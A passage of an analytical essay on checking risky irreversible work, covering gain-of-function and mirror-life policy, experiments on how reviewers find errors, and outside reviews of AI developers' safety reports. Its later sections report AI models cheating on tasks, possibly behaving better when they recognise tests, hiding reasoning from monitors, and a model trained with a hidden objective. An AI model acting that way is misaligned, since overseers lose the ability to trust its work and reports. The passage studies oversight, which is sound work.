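Fouchier's estimate only matters to someone who is more than 99.9% sure of it. The higher estimate starts from actual infections, so it deserves far more than a 1% chance of being right. If that chance is 10%, a laboratory would have to expect its work to save at least 20 lives a year, and perhaps thousands, to justify the risk. Supporters of the work might be able to show this, but they would have to do so for the particular experiment and explain why a safer one would not answer the same question.

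Comparing experiments also avoids some of the uncertainty. In 2016, Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy the government hired to study the risks and benefits, mostly reported how much riskier one kind of experiment was than another, because data on human error in laboratories were too poor for reliable absolute figures. A funder can still use these comparisons to reject the riskier of two ways to learn the same thing.

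### New rules in 2024, 2025 and 2026

In May 2024 the White House announced a policy to replace the 2017 framework. It would have sent more studies to special review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Lipsitch and Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, usually disagreed, but both welcomed the policy, and Lipsitch gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). His main complaint was that the government would still not tell the public much about the risky research it evaluated.

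That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while several other experts found its wording too vague and broad. The deadline passed without a new policy. Reason (2025) quotes Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH and wanted tighter limits, as saying he was very disappointed.

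For more than fourteen months, a pause largely replaced review of gain-of-function research. The NIH stopped 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis's prominence among supposed pandemic threats is surprising because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or weakening a vaccine's protection. Work that might fall under the ban goes to a single review body before it can receive funding. The body must confirm that its members have no conflicts of interest, should normally answer within 90 days, and must publish a yearly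 account of its recommendations.

On paper this review is more independent than the one in 2017, but it also depends on someone first recognising the danger. Researchers declare whether their own proposal might qualify. Their funding agency checks the declaration, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of those who answered no. Research also counts as potentially dangerous only if experts would give the outcome a "non-trivial likelihood", so experiments that they think could produce it but very probably won't are exempt. This spares reviewers a lot of routine work, but it relies on the experts' judgement of what is unlikely, which reviewers ought to question.

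The policy requires institutions that receive federal funds for the life sciences to report any such research they pay for with non-federal money, but it only encourages laboratories with no federal funding to follow similar rules.

Critics said the new policy was too strict or could prove too lax. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said that shutting down such broad categories of research would impede the response to future outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Gronvall, who had welcomed the 2024 rules, thought these were meant to discourage work across the whole field. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said they could in practice be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive",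 according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

Lipsitch's criticism seems the strongest, because the text is unclear on a central point. The main table prohibits dangerous gain-of-function research outright, but under a footnote, readers should weigh any contribution to medicines and vaccines against the harm. Two honest reviewers who gave the footnote different weight could reach opposite decisions about the same experiment.

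The text also gives agencies two different deadlines for issuing detailed guidance, one of 120 days (17 November 2026) and one of 180 days (mid-January 2027). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, shows no NIH guidance on the policy, and the projects the NIH had flagged were still on hold. The NIH has separately proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines that followed Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to every kind of biological hazard and cut paperwork for low-risk work.

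### Mirror life

Biologists addressed a newer danger, mirror organisms, at a much earlier stage. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but cells nearly always use only one form of each kind. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) reports estimates that it would take another 10 to 30 years. The fear is that mirror bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and crops, and have few natural predators.

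In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes that some of them had previously worked towards mirror life. *Biological risk from the mirror world* says that most of the scientists involved began as sceptics. When a journalist asked the biologist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he answered that they could not infect us, but he later signed the warning.

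The group also reversed the burden of proof applied at Cannikin. SBS quotes the group's position that nobody should make mirror organisms "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers".

The warning about mirror bacteria may be mistaken. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion is weak, since some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune responses in animals. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria. But if Perrin is right, the world still loses little by waiting. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote a later warning, points out that mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful, unlike mirror molecules. Virus researchers face a harder choice, because experiments that might help with a pandemic might also start one.

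Several institutions have since taken up the question:

- Nearly 100 scientists and ethicists met in Paris in June 2025, and many felt that self-regulation was not enough, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells, and two American funders said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms, as ECOticias reports.
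- The US policy of July 2026 includes the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban, though Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against it.

The remaining dispute is about where to stop. The UK Government's *Mirror life* summarises an expert roundtable that wanted a clear distinction between single mirror molecules and anything that can reproduce itself. Others would draw the line earlier, at mirror versions of cells' protein-building machinery. Oehm argues against drawing the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small violation would then put everyone at risk. This is sensible when progress comes in stages, since each stage makes the next one cheaper and puts it within reach of more people.

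The restraint is mostly voluntary for now. Kate Adamala, one of the biologists who issued the warning, said that virtually everyone who had been interested in making mirror cells had agreed not to. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because one laboratory that disagreed could still make them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore treats a code of conduct and voluntary commitments as preparation for stronger action by governments.

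### Reviewing what is dangerous to disclose

The details that reviewers need to see can also help someone do harm, as the biosecurity board found in 2011. It wanted the journals to print shortened papers and give the full versions to scientists with a good reason to read them. Nobody had a practical system for deciding who qualified or sending them the full papers, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The board changed its position the next month, perhaps partly because there was no workable alternative.

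One proposed remedy is to use reviewers with security clearance, who can read everything and publish only their conclusions. This works best if they also publish how they voted. Outsiders could see from the 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper that a third of the board still objected, and publishing the count didn't help anyone make a virus. However, cleared experts are few and often depend on the government for work or funding, so they may be less independent than they look.

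The July 2026 policy also limits disclosure. Members of the local committees that assess a project may have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the national body must leave sensitive information out of its annual report. Outsiders will be able to see what the national body recommended, but perhaps not enough to tell whether the recommendation was sound. AI developers have a comparable problem when they redact reviews of their models.

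Reviewing a project earlier makes disclosure safer. A proposal can also contain hazardous information, but less than a finished paper, because nobody yet knows whether the idea works or which steps matter. If the reviewers reject it, there is no successful method to hide. In 2011 the board had to keep secret a method that existed only because nobody had asked for its advice before the experiments.

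Researchers can also look for evidence that isn't itself dangerous. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants to scientists to find out how immune systems respond to mirror *molecules* and which antibiotics would still work. That would test the warning's main claims and Perrin's objections to them without making a mirror cell.

### The harms that nobody can count

Apart from the unresolved dispute over the origin of COVID-19, nobody has traced a pandemic to a gain-of-function experiment. This is very weak evidence about who was right in 2015. If laboratories have done 100 laboratory-years of the most worrying flu work, there would still be a 90% chance of no pandemic so far at Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher figure of 0.1% per laboratory-year. At Fouchier's figure, the chance would be almost exactly 100%. At the higher figure, the chance of no pandemic would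 fall below 50% only after about 700 laboratory-years.

The effect of the rules is just as hard to see. If the 2014 pause prevented an escape, there was no outbreak to observe, and if the 2025 pause delayed a tuberculosis treatment, the patients who might have benefited don't know who they are. Each side in the dispute can therefore claim large benefits for its own position and large harms from the other's without being able to show either.

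Governments could collect and publish far more information about laboratory infections, near misses and the changes reviewers ask for before approving a project. That information would still leave out researchers who thought of a dangerous experiment but never wrote a proposal because they expected reviewers to refuse it.

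## Experiments on how well checking finds errors

Researchers can measure how well reviewers find mistakes by planting some in a document and counting how many the reviewers report. Nobody can count the outbreaks that reviewers of virus research have prevented, but these experiments give a rough idea of what a group loses when it has no outside reviewers and what it could use instead.

### What reviewers of scientific papers miss

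In 1998 Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average, and none found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers or asking some to sign their reports did not change the number they found.

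Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger trial at the *British Medical Journal*. They sent 607 reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. On average, reviewers found 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors in each paper, or roughly 30%. They were best at noticing that the researchers had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way. More than 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't.

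Training some of these reviewers during the trial helped only slightly. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports. Results varied enough across the four trials that a modest effect remains possible.

These rates probably underestimate the share of errors that a reviewer of an irreversible project would find. Reviewers at the journal spent about two hours on a paper, but a group could pay someone to spend a month on its safety argument. A reviewer who has found one fatal flaw also has little reason to list the other eight.

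Even so, ordinary outside review is not very good at catching errors. If a safety argument has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, and a reviewer would notice the flaw 30% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 1.4%. Lacking a reviewer therefore matters less than a group's critics may think, and a clean report shouldn't reassure a group much. But when the stakes are high, even a weak check can be worth waiting for. In the earlier worked example, where acting at once was worth −1, waiting for a check that catches 30% of flaws would be worth about 28.

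### Why several checkers miss the same things

How much adding reviewers helps depends on whether they miss different errors. The table compares two cases in which a single reviewer finds 30% of errors on average. In the first, every error is equally hard to find. In the second, a third of the errors are easy, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding each one. The rest are hard, and the chance is 10%.

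| Reviewers working separately | Errors found, all equally hard | Errors found, a third easy and the rest hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 43% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 77% |

The reviewers in the last column never speak to each other and have no common training, but they still miss the same errors because some errors are harder to see.

The best-known test of this comes from software. Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each answer, assuming that different teams would make different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and was told not to discuss it with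 the others. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more.

Twenty-three of the programs gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, but the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. If they had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In fact, at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

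About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults occurred at both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles themselves, which is true in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The programmer with the most experience of such systems made several of the same mistakes as everyone else. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was sound and suspected that some parts of any problem are harder than others. They warned that their result came from one small problem, and that several versions might still be more reliable than one.

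Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. On the million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected by chance. Some programs written by different companies' models in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

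Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote among three failed 131 times. But one very bad program failed 10,469 times and accounts for more than half of the 387 average. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so the improvement over a typical program was much smaller than the drop from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that were peculiar to the one bad program, but not the misunderstanding that many programs shared.

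### Second checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first one gives it. Ideally the check is independent, meaning the second nurse works through the order and the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. Observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched nearly 300 nurses give 5,140 doses. The rules required an independent check for 3,563 of these, and the nurses did one for 36, or 1%. For more than nine in ten of the 3,563, a second nurse checked after the first had revealed something about what to expect.

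These double checks do not seem to have reduced errors. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without one. When the rules let nurses choose, they made fewer errors on the doses they double-checked (29 per 100, against 37 on the others), perhaps because they asked for help when they had a real doubt.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews why nurses skip the check or do it less thoroughly. Other patients interrupt them, nobody else is free, or the risk seems low. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior nurse, which could easily happen in a laboratory too.

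Independent checks do better. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that pairs of nurses noticed planted errors more often than single nurses did, though many errors still got through. In a later simulation with 82 nurses, a nurse working alone caught 66% of planted errors, and two nurses checking independently caught 78%. If the second nurse's misses had been unrelated to the first's, the pair would have caught about 89%, so the second check gave about half the improvement that unrelated misses would have given. Only nurses with at least five years in the job did better in pairs.

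Part of the explanation may be social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* argues against compulsory double checks on these grounds. It cites a project that dropped them for high-risk medicines, with no rise in errors over 40 months among 4,417 children. We would expect the same result if the checks had rarely been independent, so it is weak evidence against independent checks.

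A group can fix the most serious part of this problem with little effort by giving a colleague the question and the data, withholding the original answer, and comparing the two results only after both are written down.

### How sure experts are

The group has to decide how far to trust a number whether or not anyone has checked it. In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke reported asking seven prominent soil engineers how much higher an embankment on soft clay could go before the ground beneath it failed. Each engineer gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. The correct answer fell outside all seven ranges.

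If each range had had an independent 50% chance of containing the true value, this would happen once in 128 times. But the engineers were all judging the same embankment, so one unexpected property of the clay could have made several of them wrong at once. *Geotechnical Engineering Reliability* concludes more moderately that experts generally estimate average trends well but are overconfident about how far the true values may be from those trends.

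Physicists have a similar record. In 1986 Henrion and Fischhoff reviewed published values for physical constants and their error bars. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties lay outside ranges that should have missed only 2% of the time. In seven smaller sets of estimates, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. These results are consistent with Bailey's later and much larger comparison. So when a careful group puts the chance of being outside its range at 2%, roughly 7% to 14% is a better guess.

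People aren't always overconfident. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 21 of the students estimated how reliable their own programs were, and most guessed too low. These low estimates would not have protected anyone who relied on a vote among the programs, because they didn't show that another student's program contained the same mistake.

### Arranging for somebody to disagree

A group that can't bring in a critic can try to get criticism from its own members. It can appoint a red team to attack the plan as an enemy would. It can hold a premortem, in which everyone imagines that the project has failed and writes down why. Or it can tell one member to argue against the majority as a devil's advocate.

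Advocates of premortems often say that the method makes people 30% better at identifying why something might go wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised it, took the figure from a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which counted how many reasons people gave when they imagined an outcome as certain. The experiment didn't establish that the extra reasons were good. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than simpler kinds of criticism did. Experts tend to be overconfident, so lower confidence is probably an improvement, but a premortem that reduced confidence in a sound plan would have scored just as well.

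Schwenk's 1990 review of research on devil's advocates found that groups made better decisions with one than when they simply received an expert's recommendation. But in 2001 Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared people playing devil's advocate with people who sincerely disagreed, and found that the sincere dissenters prompted more and better ideas. Everyone knows that a devil's advocate is acting, so it is easy to listen politely to the objections and carry on. If a member of the group really thinks the step is dangerous, the group would do better to give that person time and access to the data than to assign the role to someone else.

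Armies and companies use red teams widely, but there have been very few controlled trials of them. In one relevant test from the AI company Anthropic, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's inner workings and training data. Four teams are far too few to estimate a success rate, but the result suggests that an internal critic needs full access.

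None of these methods brings in new knowledge. A red team drawn from the group can challenge some assumptions, but it will tend to overlook the ones everyone in the group takes for granted.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can now check some kinds of reasoning more thoroughly than any person could. In a formal proof, the author writes out every step in a language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each one follows from the steps before it. Writing these proofs used to be extremely slow. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The classification is a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, and the human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

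The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, but the theorem still held. This is mildly encouraging for long safety arguments, since a flawed step evidently doesn't always make the conclusion false. But mathematicians had examined this theorem from many directions for decades, and a new safety argument known only to the people who wrote it has not had that scrutiny.

Small errors remain common in proofs that nobody has formally checked. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models, and it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. A computer check of a formal proof would catch a wrong sign.

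For a secretive group, formal proof has the great advantage that software can check it on a computer in a locked room. The software verifies the deduction but does not test whether the premises fit the world. If the designers of Castle Bravo had formalised their calculation with the lithium-7 reaction left out, it would have passed the check, and the bomb would still have yielded 15 megatons.

In the earlier example of a group with doubts about its theory, model and calculations, the argument had about a 1.6% chance of a flaw. Perfect calculations would reduce that to about 1.1%, and nearly all of the remaining doubt would be about the model. Formalising the argument may also reduce that doubt a little, because the group has to write down every assumption, which makes the assumptions easier to challenge.

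AI models can also read an argument in the ordinary way and look for mistakes, including in its premises. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of them, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what today's models would catch. The shared mistakes that Ron and colleagues found are more likely to last, because models from different companies learn from much the same books and papers. The group learns from them too, so a model may accept a wrong assumption as readily as the group does. It still seems foolish not to ask several models, since it costs so little, as long as the group doesn't count each model's approval as a separate review.

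### From ordinary tasks to rare ones

Nobody has run these experiments on a group deciding whether to take a step that could kill millions of people. The results from journals, classrooms and hospital wards could underestimate or overestimate how well checking would find errors in such a group's work.

These experiments could underestimate how well checking finds errors, because the participants had little time and little at stake. A physicist who expects to die if a calculation is wrong will presumably read it more carefully than an unpaid referee reads a medical paper.

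There are better reasons to think these results overstate how well checking would work on an irreversible project. An experimenter can only plant errors that somebody has already thought of, and the worst errors in this history, such as leaving the lithium-7 reaction out of the yield calculation for Castle Bravo, were ones that nobody involved had considered. Referees and nurses also do the same job repeatedly. In the hospital simulation, a second check helped only experienced nurses, and nobody has experience of a project that is the first of its kind.

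Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rates are extremely low. Being 95% confident that two checks fail together less than once in a billion trials would take about three billion trials without a joint failure. Knight and Leveson ran one million, using a simple program and fifteen computers.

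A group can, however, test its own checkers on its own argument. One member can plant ten errors in a copy, including arithmetic slips and a few false premises, and see how many the others find. If they find four, the group has a much better idea of how far to trust their approval than it could get from a study of nurses.

It can also estimate how many real errors remain by having two people check separately and comparing their lists. Suppose that one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's errors, so if the two work independently, they presumably found half of all the errors there are. That makes 20 in total:

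Estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they found 16 errors, which leaves about 4. But people who trained together tend to find and miss the same errors, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so it is safer to treat 4 as a minimum. If the two lists are identical, the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining errors, even though two people with exactly the same blind spots would also produce identical lists.

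## What outside reviewers found at AI developers

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has looked for unknown mistakes in real safety arguments, whereas most experiments on checking use mistakes that the experimenters planted. Between October 2025 and May 2026, it published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues how large the risks from its Claude models are. METR accepted the main conclusion each time, but by the third review it no longer thought that Anthropic's own evidence was enough to support the conclusion.

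### Three reviews of one company

The first report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which people were already using. Anthropic described it as practice for obligations it might take on later. The company argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide what it was doing, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

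According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic let METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by the company's internal reviewers. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. This was a good idea because those answers could not influence what the employees said. But METR managed to interview only one employee, whose account roughly matched the company's.

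A follow-up question from METR was more useful. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it for signs of bad intentions. If training puts pressure on what a model writes there, the model may learn to leave those signs out. Anthropic first told METR that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic's staff could have found this themselves, but apparently nobody had looked closely enough until METR asked.

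An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. METR's main remaining concern was that a model might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing down its reasons. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

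That last reason was weaker by February 2026, when Anthropic made a similar argument about a more capable model, Opus 4.6. The company again shared its unredacted report, and it answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which took about three weeks, raised two major objections.

One was about Anthropic's tests of the model's values. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, in which case it might behave better in them than elsewhere. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that these tests hadn't caught. For example, in its own tests of how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model. It warned, however, that it had not looked for cheating in the same way both times.

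The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given some improvements to the software around it. Three first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five, counted their answers as negative, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model could do this.

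Anthropic also admitted to METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and probably made the model look more capable than it was. METR worried a little less about that result but slightly raised its estimate of how many undetected problems the other experiments contained. This is the right way to react to an error, even one on the side of caution.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident in this because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

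The review published in May dealt with a different danger from the same model. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, in AI or any other field. The argument rested mostly on the same survey, and this time METR saw the questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults:

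- The lowest answer on offer to the most important question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked that box.
- The survey told employees that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".
- Anthropic asked only the people with worrying answers to clarify them. METR had no reason to think that the company pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.
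- One of the five never directly answered the question in the end, and Anthropic counted that person as a "no".

The first fault matters more than the miscounted answer, because even a correct count of 16 out of 16 would have been consistent with a wide range of risk levels. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

METR also found gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction might still speed up progress dramatically. Anthropic had also assumed that automation would show up in AI research before it became dangerous in other fields. METR thought this was probably true, but that Anthropic should have argued for it.

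METR (2026) found the evidence in the report on Opus 4.6 "inadequate" and said it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do this kind of research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it could.

Anthropic responded fairly well to the criticism. It revised the sabotage report during the March review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR expected the company to correct the miscounted answer after the May review. METR recommends reading its reviews of the original versions, which show what the company was prepared to rely on before anyone outside objected.

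### Evidence that arrives after the step

METR was right to use the later evidence. Its job was to assess how dangerous the model was, and ignoring months of experience would have made its assessment worse. But a group that must decide before taking an irreversible step can't rely on this kind of evidence.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and half of those disasters would happen in the first two months. If two months pass without one, the remaining chance is about 0.5%, so a reviewer should feel more confident. But everybody was already exposed to the other 0.5%, and watching what happened after the release did not make releasing the model any safer.

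Monitoring a released model helps if the developer can still act on what it finds and the first incident isn't a disaster. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off after a small incident, before a large one happens. This makes the release partly reversible and METR's reliance on later evidence more reasonable.

Months of public use without a known incident are also better evidence about some dangers than others. Many people would like an AI model to do their research for them, so if Opus 4.6 could have done it, somebody would probably have noticed. That makes public use fairly strong evidence for METR's conclusion in May. It is weaker evidence about sabotage, because a model could, for example, corrupt its successor's training data in its first month without anyone noticing for a year.

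For a group considering a step it can't undo, the useful finding in the May review is that the original evidence was inadequate. If releasing Opus 4.6 had been irreversible, METR's later agreement would have come too late to justify the release.

Even a review just before release can be too late, because developers use their models internally first. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, discussed an attack by OpenAI's AI systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argued that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It wanted outsiders to work inside AI companies while they train and use their models.

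### Moving the reviewers inside

Anthropic promised to do this in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 12 September by promising "employee-like access". An outsider who works inside an AI company on roughly these terms is called an embedded evaluator. METR had staff inside Anthropic in October. Early in November it published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development, which caused concern in the field. So METR can evidently publish findings that are awkward for the company.

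OpenAI took longer to settle its terms. On 22 September it announced that outside groups could assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The same day it published principles for assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a waiting period is sensible for a security hole, but it would also allow a company to delay bad news.

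On 16 November OpenAI named four groups:

- Apollo is to send six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers.
- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception.
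- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is to help monitor and debug training.

Independent reviewers must be competent, have no stake in the result, be able to see the evidence and be free to report what they find. These groups are clearly competent in their own areas, though METR said in May that it lacked the expertise in biological, chemical and cyber threats to check one of Anthropic's assumptions. The table compares the arrangements on the other three conditions.

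| Arrangement | Stake in the result | Sight of the evidence | Freedom to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's three reviews of Anthropic | Takes no payment, but needs companies to give it access | Full reports and written answers, but often only summaries of the data | Anthropic could redact secrets, and in 2026 could veto publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Has worked with OpenAI on several earlier projects | Selected models and training records; approved employees | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
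| METR at OpenAI | Takes no payment | Records and saved versions of the model from one training run | OpenAI can redact confidential details |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff | A handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and bars results on models it uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | The inner workings of models in training | Will publish some findings |

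Goodfire's work is the furthest from independent review. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says it looks a lot like contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an outside check.

The other groups have less obvious ties. People move between evaluators and developers, as in any small field. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo in 2023 and later worked on safety at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, so the company has at least recognised the problem.

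### Who may remove what

An embedded evaluator sees trade secrets and information that could help people misuse a model, so the company can fairly ask for some redactions. But outsiders can't tell whether the company has removed that kind of information or something that would embarrass it.

Because METR has reviewed Anthropic's redactions, a reader who trusts METR doesn't have to trust Anthropic about the missing text. METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its 2026 sabotage report. It judged that publishing them would have had some downside for the company without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could have released some of the information in one of them. In 2025, METR also persuaded Anthropic to publish a summary of some redacted evidence about how much Opus 4's abilities differed from those of earlier models.

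In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic had the right to remove secrets and also a general right to stop METR from publishing, which is harder to justify. It never used this veto, and its checks led METR only to make one minor point less revealing. METR was also free to tell people that it was reviewing the reports, so they would have noticed if a review had never appeared. But a reviewer who knows that a company can block its work, and who hopes to be invited back, has a reason to soften its criticism. There is no evidence that METR did so, and the May review is fairly critical. METR says it wants to move to agreements that only let companies redact.

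METR already has better terms for a joint study of four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each decide which of their private evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no secrets, and every reviewer working under a confidentiality agreement should be free to make one or to refuse.

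Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the restrictions on its work in unusual detail. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce can say publicly if these removals meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version.

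The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. The public knows least about these models, and the case for embedding evaluators depended partly on the danger from unreleased models. If Transluce found something alarming in one of them, it could tell the board's committee but not the public. The officials who read Russell Train's memorandum before the Cannikin test were in a similar position.

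### What critics say about access

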